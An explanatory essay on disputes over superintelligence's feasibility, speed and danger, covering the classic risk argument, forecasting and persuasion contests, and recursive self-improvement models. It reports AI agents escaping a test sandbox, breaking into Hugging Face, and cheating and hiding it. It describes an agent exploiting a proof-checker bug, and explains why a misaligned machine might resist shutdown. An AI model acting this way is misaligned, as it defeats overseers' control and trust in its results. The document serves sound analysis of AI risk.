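# How Much Would Superintelligence Change? The Dispute over Its Impact, Speed and Danger

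## The questions in dispute

Superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all fields of interest. No such machine exists. Experts disagree about whether anyone can build one, and they disagree even more about what would follow. Some expect an upheaval within a few years that could end in human extinction. Others expect a slow change like the one electricity brought, and many think the idea is too remote or too muddled to plan around.

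The idea of superintelligence is nearly as old as research on artificial intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he wrote that someone would more likely than not build such a machine before the twentieth century ended, but nobody did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later brought the subject to a wide public. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he noted that since the 1940s forecasters had kept placing human-level machines about twenty years ahead, but he pointed out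 that this poor record doesn't show that the machines are impossible.

### The vocabulary

A superintelligence would have to outdo the best humans in nearly every field, including the best mathematicians at proofs and the best diplomats at negotiation. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it could only play chess. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom also excluded companies and scientific communities. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Bostrom deliberately left open how a superintelligence works and whether it is conscious, so a person can take any side in the dispute without a theory of machine consciousness.

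Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that can learn, adapt and act on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in Asterisk by two groups of writers who otherwise disagree, uses the phrase "humans in the cloud" for this idea and takes a travel agent as a benchmark. A travel agent asked for a flight to Paris may book an inconvenient departure time, but won't book a ticket to London. A strong AGI would be at least that dependable, and could then learn a different job as well as a talented person could. "Human-level" AI is a looser term. In the expert surveys that Bostrom reports, it meant a machine able to do most human professions as well as a *typical* human, and such a machine might arrive well before strong AGI.

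People who agree that AI "will be transformative" can have very different futures in mind. The word can mean that AI would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. For a sense of scale, Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that output doubled every 909 years in farming societies and doubles every 6.3 years in a fully industrial one. People also use the word for much smaller changes. The joint essay in Asterisk calls AI potentially as transformative as the internet, which let people book flights and do their banking without speaking to anyone.

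Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. For example, if a laboratory went from a human-level system in January to a superintelligence in April, that would be a fast takeoff. Bostrom uses a stricter scale. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to part of Bostrom's book, his fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, his moderate one months or years, and his slow one decades or centuries.

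Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. The standard example of failure is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too. Control, by contrast, means limiting the harm an AI system can do, whatever its goals, for instance by cutting off its internet access.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. An engineered virus that left no survivors would be an existential catastrophe. The "flash crash" of May 2010 was not one. Trading programs helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off American share prices in an afternoon, but prices soon recovered most of the loss. Definitions vary. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reserve the term mainly for extinction because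 most of the public argument is about extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also include a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world where AI systems hold political power but people still run their private lives, which the definition at the start of this paragraph would include if the loss of control were severe and permanent. So when two people give different probabilities of "existential catastrophe", part of the difference may come from their definitions.

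### Where AI stands

As of December 2026, the strongest public systems, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, work as agents that take many steps on their own to reach a goal. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In tests that OpenAI ran between May and July 2026, some agents found unexpected ways to communicate with one another, got out of their isolated test environment onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. This took skill, but the agents were not dependable. Some of their assigned tasks were impossible without cheating, and some agents cheated and tried to hide it. Such systems are very capable at some hard tasks but still fall short of strong AGI, which would have to be as dependable as a top professional at nearly everything.

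### Five questions

People who say they are worried or unworried about superintelligence are usually answering five questions at once: whether anyone can build it, when it would arrive, how quickly it would follow human-level AI, how much it would change, and whether it would be dangerous. The answers depend on each other less than they seem to.

Bostrom's views show that someone can give weight to a late arrival and still see great danger. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) declined to say whether human-level AI would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. But he called a quick passage from there to superintelligence likely, and described one scenario in which it takes weeks or even hours. He left open whether the result would be good or bad. In his 2014 book of the same title, he thought that the surveyed experts gave too little weight to late arrival dates.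 He also gave higher odds than they did to superintelligence following soon after human-level AI, and to an outcome either extremely good or extremely bad.

Someone else can expect enormous change and no danger. A person who believes that any sufficiently intelligent being will recognise what is morally right and act on it might expect a superintelligence to cure most diseases and reorganise the economy within a decade, without fearing it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, takes a similar view of the danger. She regards the talk of machines destroying humanity as speculative, and doubts that a superintelligent system, if people did build one, would fail to care about human values. Good saw a danger in delay. "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," he wrote, but he added that the outcome would be good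 only if the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

AI could be dangerous even without a takeoff. Cappelen and colleagues think that AI of roughly human-level intelligence could threaten humanity's survival. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slower route, in which many smaller AI-induced harms weaken economic and political structures until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. People may also misuse systems far less capable than a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which researchers showed that an AI system meant for designing medicines could generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons.

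People often mistake evidence on one of these questions for evidence on another, so it is important to keep them separate. The slow spread of electricity, for example, is some evidence of how quickly firms and households adopt a new technology, but very little evidence of whether a machine's goals will match its makers' intentions. An answer about speed should still influence one's answer about danger, without settling it, because a fast takeoff would leave people less time to notice and correct a mistake.

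### The classic case for concern

The classic argument for worrying combines Good's idea of machines that design machines with Bostrom's account of the goals such machines would have. A different kind of sceptic disputes each premise. Several of the names below come from the *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an online catalogue of reasons not to worry, and its author coined some of those names.

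1. It is possible to build machines as intelligent as humans, and machines far more intelligent than that. *Impossibility sceptics* disagree. Some hold that true intelligence needs a biological brain. Others hold that intelligence is not one quantity, so that "far more of it" has no clear meaning.
2. People will build human-level AI within a period worth planning for. *When-sceptics* expect training data, computing power or present methods to give out long before then. People who foresee a worldwide ban reject this premise too.
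3. Superintelligence will follow, because human-level AI can improve the process that produces AI, so that each generation helps to build a better one (recursive self-improvement). *Bottleneck sceptics* reply that some part of the process, such as gathering data from the real world, will not speed up and will hold back the rest.
4. A superintelligence could get its way against human opposition. *How-sceptics* point out that the most intelligent people are not the most powerful ones, and that whoever controls the hardware controls the machine.
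5. By default, a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with human survival. *Why-sceptics* expect it to be benevolent or obedient, or simply to have aims that do people no harm.
6. People will neither correct those goals nor stop the machine in time. *Solvabilists* think that researchers will find a solution before they need it.

If all six hold, superintelligence leads to existential catastrophe. A few people, labeled "Anthropociders" in the taxonomy, accept that conclusion but deny that it would be bad.

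Newcomers to the subject tend to find the premise about goals the oddest, but it doesn't require a malicious machine. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, the reasoning begins with the Midas problem, which is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so the machine's goal will probably be somewhat off. The next step is that certain things help to achieve the goal, whatever it is. A machine that no longer exists can't finish its task, and one with more resources can usually do it better. Bostrom calls these instrumental goals, meaning things worth having only for the sake of something else. A machine that pursued them would have a reason to resist when its makers discovered the mistake and tried to switch it off.

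The six premises don't require a fast takeoff. Speed matters to the last premise because it determines how much time people have. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom expected the transition to superintelligence to be pivotal even if it was gradual and involved many competing systems.

Cappelen and colleagues reduce the argument that AI threatens human survival to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then identify four main ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles may prevent AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If extremely powerful systems are built, their goals may keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the ones that would. Any one of these would be enough, so the paper compares them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident has to pass through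 a hole in every slice.

Some arithmetic shows why this leaves so much room for disagreement. If someone gives each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones above it are true, the chance that all six hold is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. That person finds every step plausible and thinks the catastrophe will probably not happen, but still has good reason to be alarmed. The figure also excludes the additional risks from misuse and slow erosion. A sceptic who wants to dismiss the risk altogether has to be very confident that at least one premise is false, and mild doubts about all six are not enough.

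### Two texts from 2025

Much of the recent argument concerns two long pieces published within two weeks of each other in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have an impact over the next decade "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". It is a dated scenario in which a fictional American company automates its own research and, during 2027, produces AI that surpasses all humans at all tasks. In one ending the race continues, and in the other it slows. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely date, but their median estimates were somewhat later, according to a note now attached to *AI 2027*.

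The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because building useful products and getting people to adopt them takes far longer than inventing new methods. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", reject fast takeoff, and think that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

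Narayanan and Kapoor hold the normal technology view. The opposing rapid-impact view is that AI will soon automate its own development and then change the world within years. The two sides disagree more about forecasts than about hypotheticals. In the joint essay, both teams accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it that soon because they think building it would take a long period of learning from real-world use.

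## Whether greater intelligence would bring greater power

People often picture superintelligence by placing animals on a line, with a mouse near one end, a human some way along, and a machine so far ahead that the gap between mouse and human looks small. Narayanan and Kapoor had this picture in mind when they called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, quotes the core of their argument in the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is poorly defined, especially across species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. They also think it is the wrong thing to measure because, in their view, power determines AI's impact. By power they mean the ability to modify one's environment.

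Intelligence here means a general ability to learn and to work out how to reach goals. A capability is a particular thing a person or system can do, such as translating a contract or designing a radar. Power requires more than either, because other people and institutions usually have to cooperate. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the cost of not upgrading it is obvious. More intelligent engineers wouldn't obviously help, since the hard part is reforming the institutions.

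Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human power comes more from tools than from brains. Someone brought from the prehistoric savanna to the present could not forecast an election, because they would lack training, polling data and computers. AI is another such tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. On this view, comparing a future machine with an unaided human is a mistake, because the people who face it will have machines too. The Ezra Klein Show's interview with Narayanan on 9 October 2026 took its title, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, from this claim.

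### A vague scale can still separate extremes

Alexander's favourite answer to the objection that intelligence has no single scale is a parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017). In it, Garfinkel and colleagues apply the usual arguments against superintelligence to size, and conclude that no machine could ever be larger than a human. In the AI Futures Project's retelling, a snake forty feet long and six inches wide might be larger or smaller than a person, depending on what one measures. If size means weight, a hot air balloon may have a negative size. A person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. People can still say that a jumbo jet is larger than a human, even though size has no single scale.

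Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. Nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and someone who refused to say so would make bad predictions about both Mozart and the shrew.

Bostrom's definition doesn't need a scale. To compare a student who is good at mathematics and bad at music with one who is the reverse, a teacher has to decide how much each subject counts. But a student who is better at both ranks higher however the subjects are weighted. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense greatly outperforms people in virtually all fields, so it would rank higher under almost any weighting. "Incoherent" is therefore too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote in AI as Normal Technology that superintelligence is incoherent *or impossible*, depending on the definition. Impossibility is the more serious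 objection, and it would hold if there were little room to improve on the best humans in many of the fields that matter.

The parody also does not answer the point about power, since Mozart could not have made the shrews do anything by composing. But the appeal to tools has a weakness too. Suppose an AI adviser gives better answers than its user on every question. A user who always takes its advice will do as well as the AI would alone, so people with AI never fall behind AI. But that user contributes only permission, and keeps power only as long as the adviser does what the user wants. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep that kind of control even over systems whose goals are not aligned, but if they are wrong, the appeal to tools is a weak answer.

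### The limit that chance sets

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view testable with predictions about two skills at which they think the best humans are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both skills matter to the dispute about power because an AI without a body or an army would have to foresee the results of its plans and get people to carry them out.

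The limit in question is *irreducible error*, the part of a predictor's error that comes from chance in the events themselves. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance *p* and a forecaster gives it a probability *q*, the expected score is

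(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Better judgement can reduce only the first term, at best to zero. If the chance of rain is 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and still expects a score of 0.21. Someone with no idea who says 50 per cent expects 0.25, which is only 0.04 worse. Someone who is certain of rain expects 0.30 and so does worse than someone with no idea.

The "true chance" in this formula depends on what information exists. A close election is nearly a coin toss to someone with one old poll, but much more predictable to someone with fifty new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say in AI as Normal Technology that irreducible error is not a fixed number. But they deny that forecasting resembles chess, where computation alone gives a machine a decisive advantage. They think a trained team with fairly simple software can already make forecasts nearly as accurate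 as the data allow.

Alexander agrees that every field has some such limit, and even that forecasting may be close to it, but he sees no reason to put the limit at the level of the best humans. The AI Futures Project suggests that an observer in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", a small group of people who beat the previous best, and better ways of combining many people's forecasts came later. On this view, treating the current best as the final limit is like clocking the fastest human runner at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. The analogy is a little unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that the remaining room for improvement is small, not that human performance is fixed. A contest can test their claim.

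### AI against the best forecasters

In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. The first serious claim of a match came that November. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, said the system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's standing test of AI forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives the scores as 0.108 for the system and 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. But the system answered the questions after they had resolved, so its searches could turn up articles written after the event. Its developers found such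 leaks in 1.65 per cent of search results.

By July 2026 the claim no longer depended on questions about the past. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, argued that AI had reached the top level of forecasting, partly because a founder had told him of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. That is weak evidence, since founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* responded to Alexander with data two weeks later. Systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

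"Indistinguishable" here means that the data can't rule out a tie, but they can't rule out a modest human lead either. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolated from there. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, objected to this in *Not So Fast*. It said that its superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, but in 2024 had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. It also suspected that models were copying market prices, because ForecastBench shows entrants the current price for market questions, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

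*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, followed up this suspicion. It found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August reliably beat the market price, after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This could be because market prices are already near the limit that chance sets on accuracy, or because the benchmark has too few questions to reveal a small advantage.

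Superforecasters can sometimes beat a market. On the eve of the November 2026 elections, they forecast 16 US Senate races more accurately than the prediction market Polymarket, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101 if the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska, and 0.108 against 0.130 if the Republican did. But the races were all held on the same day, so they were not independent tests. The superforecasters were more confident than the market in Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, all of whom won, so one correct hunch about the national mood could explain much of the lead. The comparison also did not include an AI system.

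Metaculus runs a test that avoids both the old baseline and the leaks. A team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the best AI bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. In the table, a score of zero means a tie and a negative score means the Pros did better. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's score per question against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
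|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap was tiny compared with how much scores varied between questions. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Individual humans still held the top four places on the combined leaderboard, but Pros took six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

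The sceptics' prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far. AI has caught up with trained humans, but no contest described here shows it meaningfully ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is still much less secure than it was in mid-2025, when the Pros led by 20 points. If people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, the bots should now stall at about the Pros' level; otherwise, they should pass them within a few seasons. The improvement between spring and summer was too small to tell which is happening.

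de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives a reason to expect the bots to pass. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and he has since changed his mind. (He now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.) He used to think that judgement was the heart of forecasting. He now suspects that people rely on judgement largely because they don't have time for the analysis, and an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The results were public, but few human forecasters would have had the time, or the Amharic, to use them. A machine could win in this way even if people judged perfectly the evidence that they had read.

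Human and AI forecasters are also becoming harder to separate, because professional forecasters now use language models too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, by now an old model, made human forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. That fits the claim that tools raise human ability, but it could also make the prediction impossible to refute, since a human team allowed to use any AI can always match the best one by copying it. Narayanan and Kapoor specified "simple automated tools", which hardly describes a frontier model.

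### Persuasion

Experiments on persuasion have gone worse for the sceptics, although the stakes were low. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions while a partner in a chat window argued for a particular answer. The partner was either another participant, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human partners arguing for wrong answers lowered the quiz takers' accuracy by about 8 percentage points compared with people who worked alone, while Claude lowered it by about 15. Wrong answers cost the quiz takers money, so the AI led people to act against their own interest more often than the humans did.

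Still, the prediction was about *trained* humans, and the human persuaders in this experiment were ordinary participants offered a small bonus. A professional fraudster might have done better than they or the AI did. The quiz takers also had little to lose and often no way to check the answer, whereas someone asked by an AI to hand over their savings has reason to stop and call a friend. The experiment shows that AI can out-persuade ordinary people, but not whether it can beat the best human persuaders when a lot is at stake.

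A much larger study suggests that a model's persuasiveness depends less on its intelligence than on how it is trained and instructed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Training a model specifically for persuasion made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions added up to 27 per cent. Using larger models or tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. Both training and instructions worked by getting models to give more information, and when they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate. The study measured opinions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

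Skill in a single conversation is also a poor measure of power. The AI Futures Project estimates that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day. An AI that was no more persuasive than a good salesperson, but could talk to that many people at once, would have more influence than any salesperson ever has. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor win their bet on persuasion, they could be wrong about how much power persuasion would bring.

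### Checking an answer and testing it on the world

Mathematics has no irreducible error, because a statement either follows from the axioms or doesn't. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics. Several systems earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, and in the months before and after, AI agents settled more than a dozen open research questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

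This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected relatively few real-world cognitive tasks to be like chess, where human limitations let AI far surpass people. The research questions had answers that no mathematician had found, though some may have stayed open only because few people had tried them. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that an AI agent is a very good tool that still needs a mathematician. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, several people doubted that the agents could explain their research well enough to write a paper on their own.

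A fast check lets a machine learn quickly from failure. It can try thousands of proofs and throw away the ones that don't work. DeepMind's AlphaZero similarly learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated trial and correction, but this took more than two decades because a failed attempt on a public road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same constraint wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, as in drug testing and economic policy. They think societies won't, and shouldn't, allow an AI to run such experiments at the speed of chess games.

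The AI Futures Project replies that present AI learns too little from each example. A teenager can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so learning to drive need not take two decades, and an AI that learned as efficiently would need far less data. This is a good reply about driving, and it may also apply to persuasion, since every chat provides some feedback within minutes. Feedback on forecasts takes longer, because forecasters have to wait for events such as elections, but it doesn't require an experiment.

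The reply works less well for medicine, because learning more from each trial reduces the number of trials needed but doesn't shorten each one. Suppose researchers now test ten drugs to find one that works. A superintelligence that always picked the right drug would spare them nine failed trials, which would be an enormous gain. But the remaining trial would still take five years if it had to measure whether patients survive that long.

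## Whether AI could improve itself into superintelligence

AI experiments run on computers, unlike drug trials, so AI research is one of the first sciences that AI might speed up dramatically. Faster AI research would then produce better AI for the other sciences. The third premise in the classic case for concern, that superintelligence will follow human-level AI, depends on AI speeding up AI research in this way.

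### Good's argument and the gap in it

Good argues that if a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines would also be better designers and could design still better ones. Each improvement would bring the next one sooner, and machines would soon far exceed human intelligence.

The last step doesn't follow from the others. The designers get better, but the problem also gets harder, because they have already made the easy improvements. Suppose each machine is 10 per cent better at design than the one before, but the next improvement is always 20 per cent harder to find. The machines would keep improving, but more and more slowly. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not, either because ideas become harder to find or because a shortage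 of something else, such as computing power, holds the process back.

"Self-improvement" can also mean different things. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* illustrates Good's idea with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times, without studying any human games. Within days it could beat earlier versions that had defeated the best human players. But people wrote its learning program, which stayed the same throughout, and the practice made it better only at Go. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review, distinguishes this kind of improvement, in which a system learns from data it has produced, from changes to the system's own design, which is what Good had in mind. It adds a third kind, in which many AI agents specialise and divide up the work,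 as human professions do. Learning from self-made data is plausibly under way already, since companies can train a new model on the best work of an old one.

### When the loop speeds up

A standard economic model of how ideas accumulate shows what Good's last step would require. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, *A* doubles. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700. In the model,

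growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 74 per cent faster, because some of them try the same things. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then each time *A* doubles, the same team improves it at half the previous rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: deleting duplicated text from the training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data.

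As long as people do the research, *R* rises only when companies hire more researchers or buy more computers. The leading AI companies have been doing both very quickly, and their staff has doubled or tripled each year, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI did the research, software that was twice as efficient could run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so *R* would rise in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

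In the table, λ is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a year. Each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before if β is 0.6, and 1.15 times as long if β is 1.

| β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 13.8 months | 3.5 years | 20 years |

With β at 0.6, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Mathematicians call the point where growth becomes infinite a singularity. No real system could reach it, and Genewein and colleagues note that natural systems usually hit some limit long before then, so their growth follows an S-shaped curve.

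An accelerating loop isn't necessarily fast. Even with β at 0.6, software would take nearly six years to double in efficiency ten times, a roughly thousandfold gain. A slowing loop can also begin very fast. If β is 1 but automation suddenly multiplies research effort by 30, the first doubling would take 24 days instead of a year, and all ten would take about 16 months, although each would take longer than the last. So even if λ is smaller than β, which rules out an explosion, progress could still be fast enough to cause an upheaval.

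*A* measures efficiency, not intelligence. Software a thousand times as efficient lets a company run a thousand times as many copies of a model, or train a much larger one, but neither necessarily produces a thousand times the ability. Genewein and colleagues consider whether abilities may grow in proportion to the computing power that efficiency frees up, or by only a fixed step with each tenfold increase in that power. In the second case, even exponential growth in efficiency would improve abilities only at a steady rate.

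### Diminishing returns

The AI researcher François Chollet argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2017 by pointing to science, which he said already improves itself. Discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, he argued, but science still advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists keeps multiplying. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an explosion would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, which is a lot to assume if good ideas keep getting harder to find.

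The computer chip industry is the usual example of research getting harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their customary rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But they argue that AI could make it faster to add researchers. Training a human researcher takes years, while a laboratory with a competent AI researcher could run about twenty times as many copies within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

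That reply shows that a laboratory could obtain one enormous increase in research effort very quickly, but not where the next one would come from. For the loop to sustain itself, the first batch of AI researchers has to make the software efficient enough to run the next, larger batch, and whether they can again depends on λ and β.

Chollet's comparison also has a weakness, because a discovery in chemistry doesn't directly create more chemists, whereas a discovery in AI software could let the same computers run more AI researchers. The history of science shows that β is well above zero, which the model already assumes. To rule out an explosion, a sceptic has to show that β is also greater than λ.

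### Bottlenecks

More researchers may achieve little if one part of their work stays slow. Computer scientists call the rule that governs this Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the work runs *k* times faster, the whole runs

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times faster. Speeding up 90 per cent of a job tenfold makes the whole job about 5.3 times faster. Even if that 90 per cent took no time at all, the whole would be only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as it ever did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report with figures from inside the company, describes an example. As AI increased the amount of code that the company produced, the people reviewing it became the new bottleneck.

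The tenfold limit rises as AI takes over more of the work, reaching a hundredfold at 99 per cent. The formula also assumes that nobody can compensate for the slow part by doing more of the rest, but a team short of code reviewers can run more automatic tests. Tadepalli allows for some substitution of this kind. With the degree of substitution used in that paper, automating 90 per cent of research tasks could raise research output about 370-fold if AI labour on those tasks were unlimited. In practice, a company has a fixed number of chips in any given month and has to spread them more thinly as its AI takes on more tasks.

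Experiments are the most likely bottleneck in AI research. Suppose a project spends 60 per cent of its time on thinking and programming, and 40 per cent waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that did all the thinking and programming instantly would make the project only 2.5 times faster. But a better researcher might need fewer experiments, or learn as much from small ones. The speedup therefore depends on how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

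In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, a measure called the elasticity of substitution. They used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek to see how the companies' mix of staff and computing power changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity above 1 means researchers can largely replace computing power, while one near 0 means extra researchers are useless without extra computing power.

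The estimate was 2.58 using raw computing power, but about 0 using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Computing has become cheaper, but the largest models have grown so much that each full-size experiment costs more. The first result allows for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, while the second almost rules it out.

The data can't settle which is right. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. OpenAI reportedly used a third as much computing power for research as for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that this amounts to assuming a constant number of full-size experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that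 experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs about 10 per cent.

The size of training runs could also hold the loop back. Many algorithmic improvements seem to help large training runs more than small ones. If a new method works only in a run ten times larger than a company can afford, the company will have to wait for more chips even if an AI researcher discovers the method tomorrow. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their companies kept building bigger computers. If the computers stopped growing, researchers might look for other methods.

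A self-improving system also needs a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, although other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. If a company had trained its next model on the highest-scoring agents, that model would have been better at cheating. The problem is worse when AI is better than people at the task, because people can no longer easily check the results.

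Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the most important limits on AI progress lie outside the laboratory, because learning from real-world use is slow. This objection is much stronger against superintelligence than against rapid progress in software, where it is weak because a computer can immediately test whether a program runs faster.

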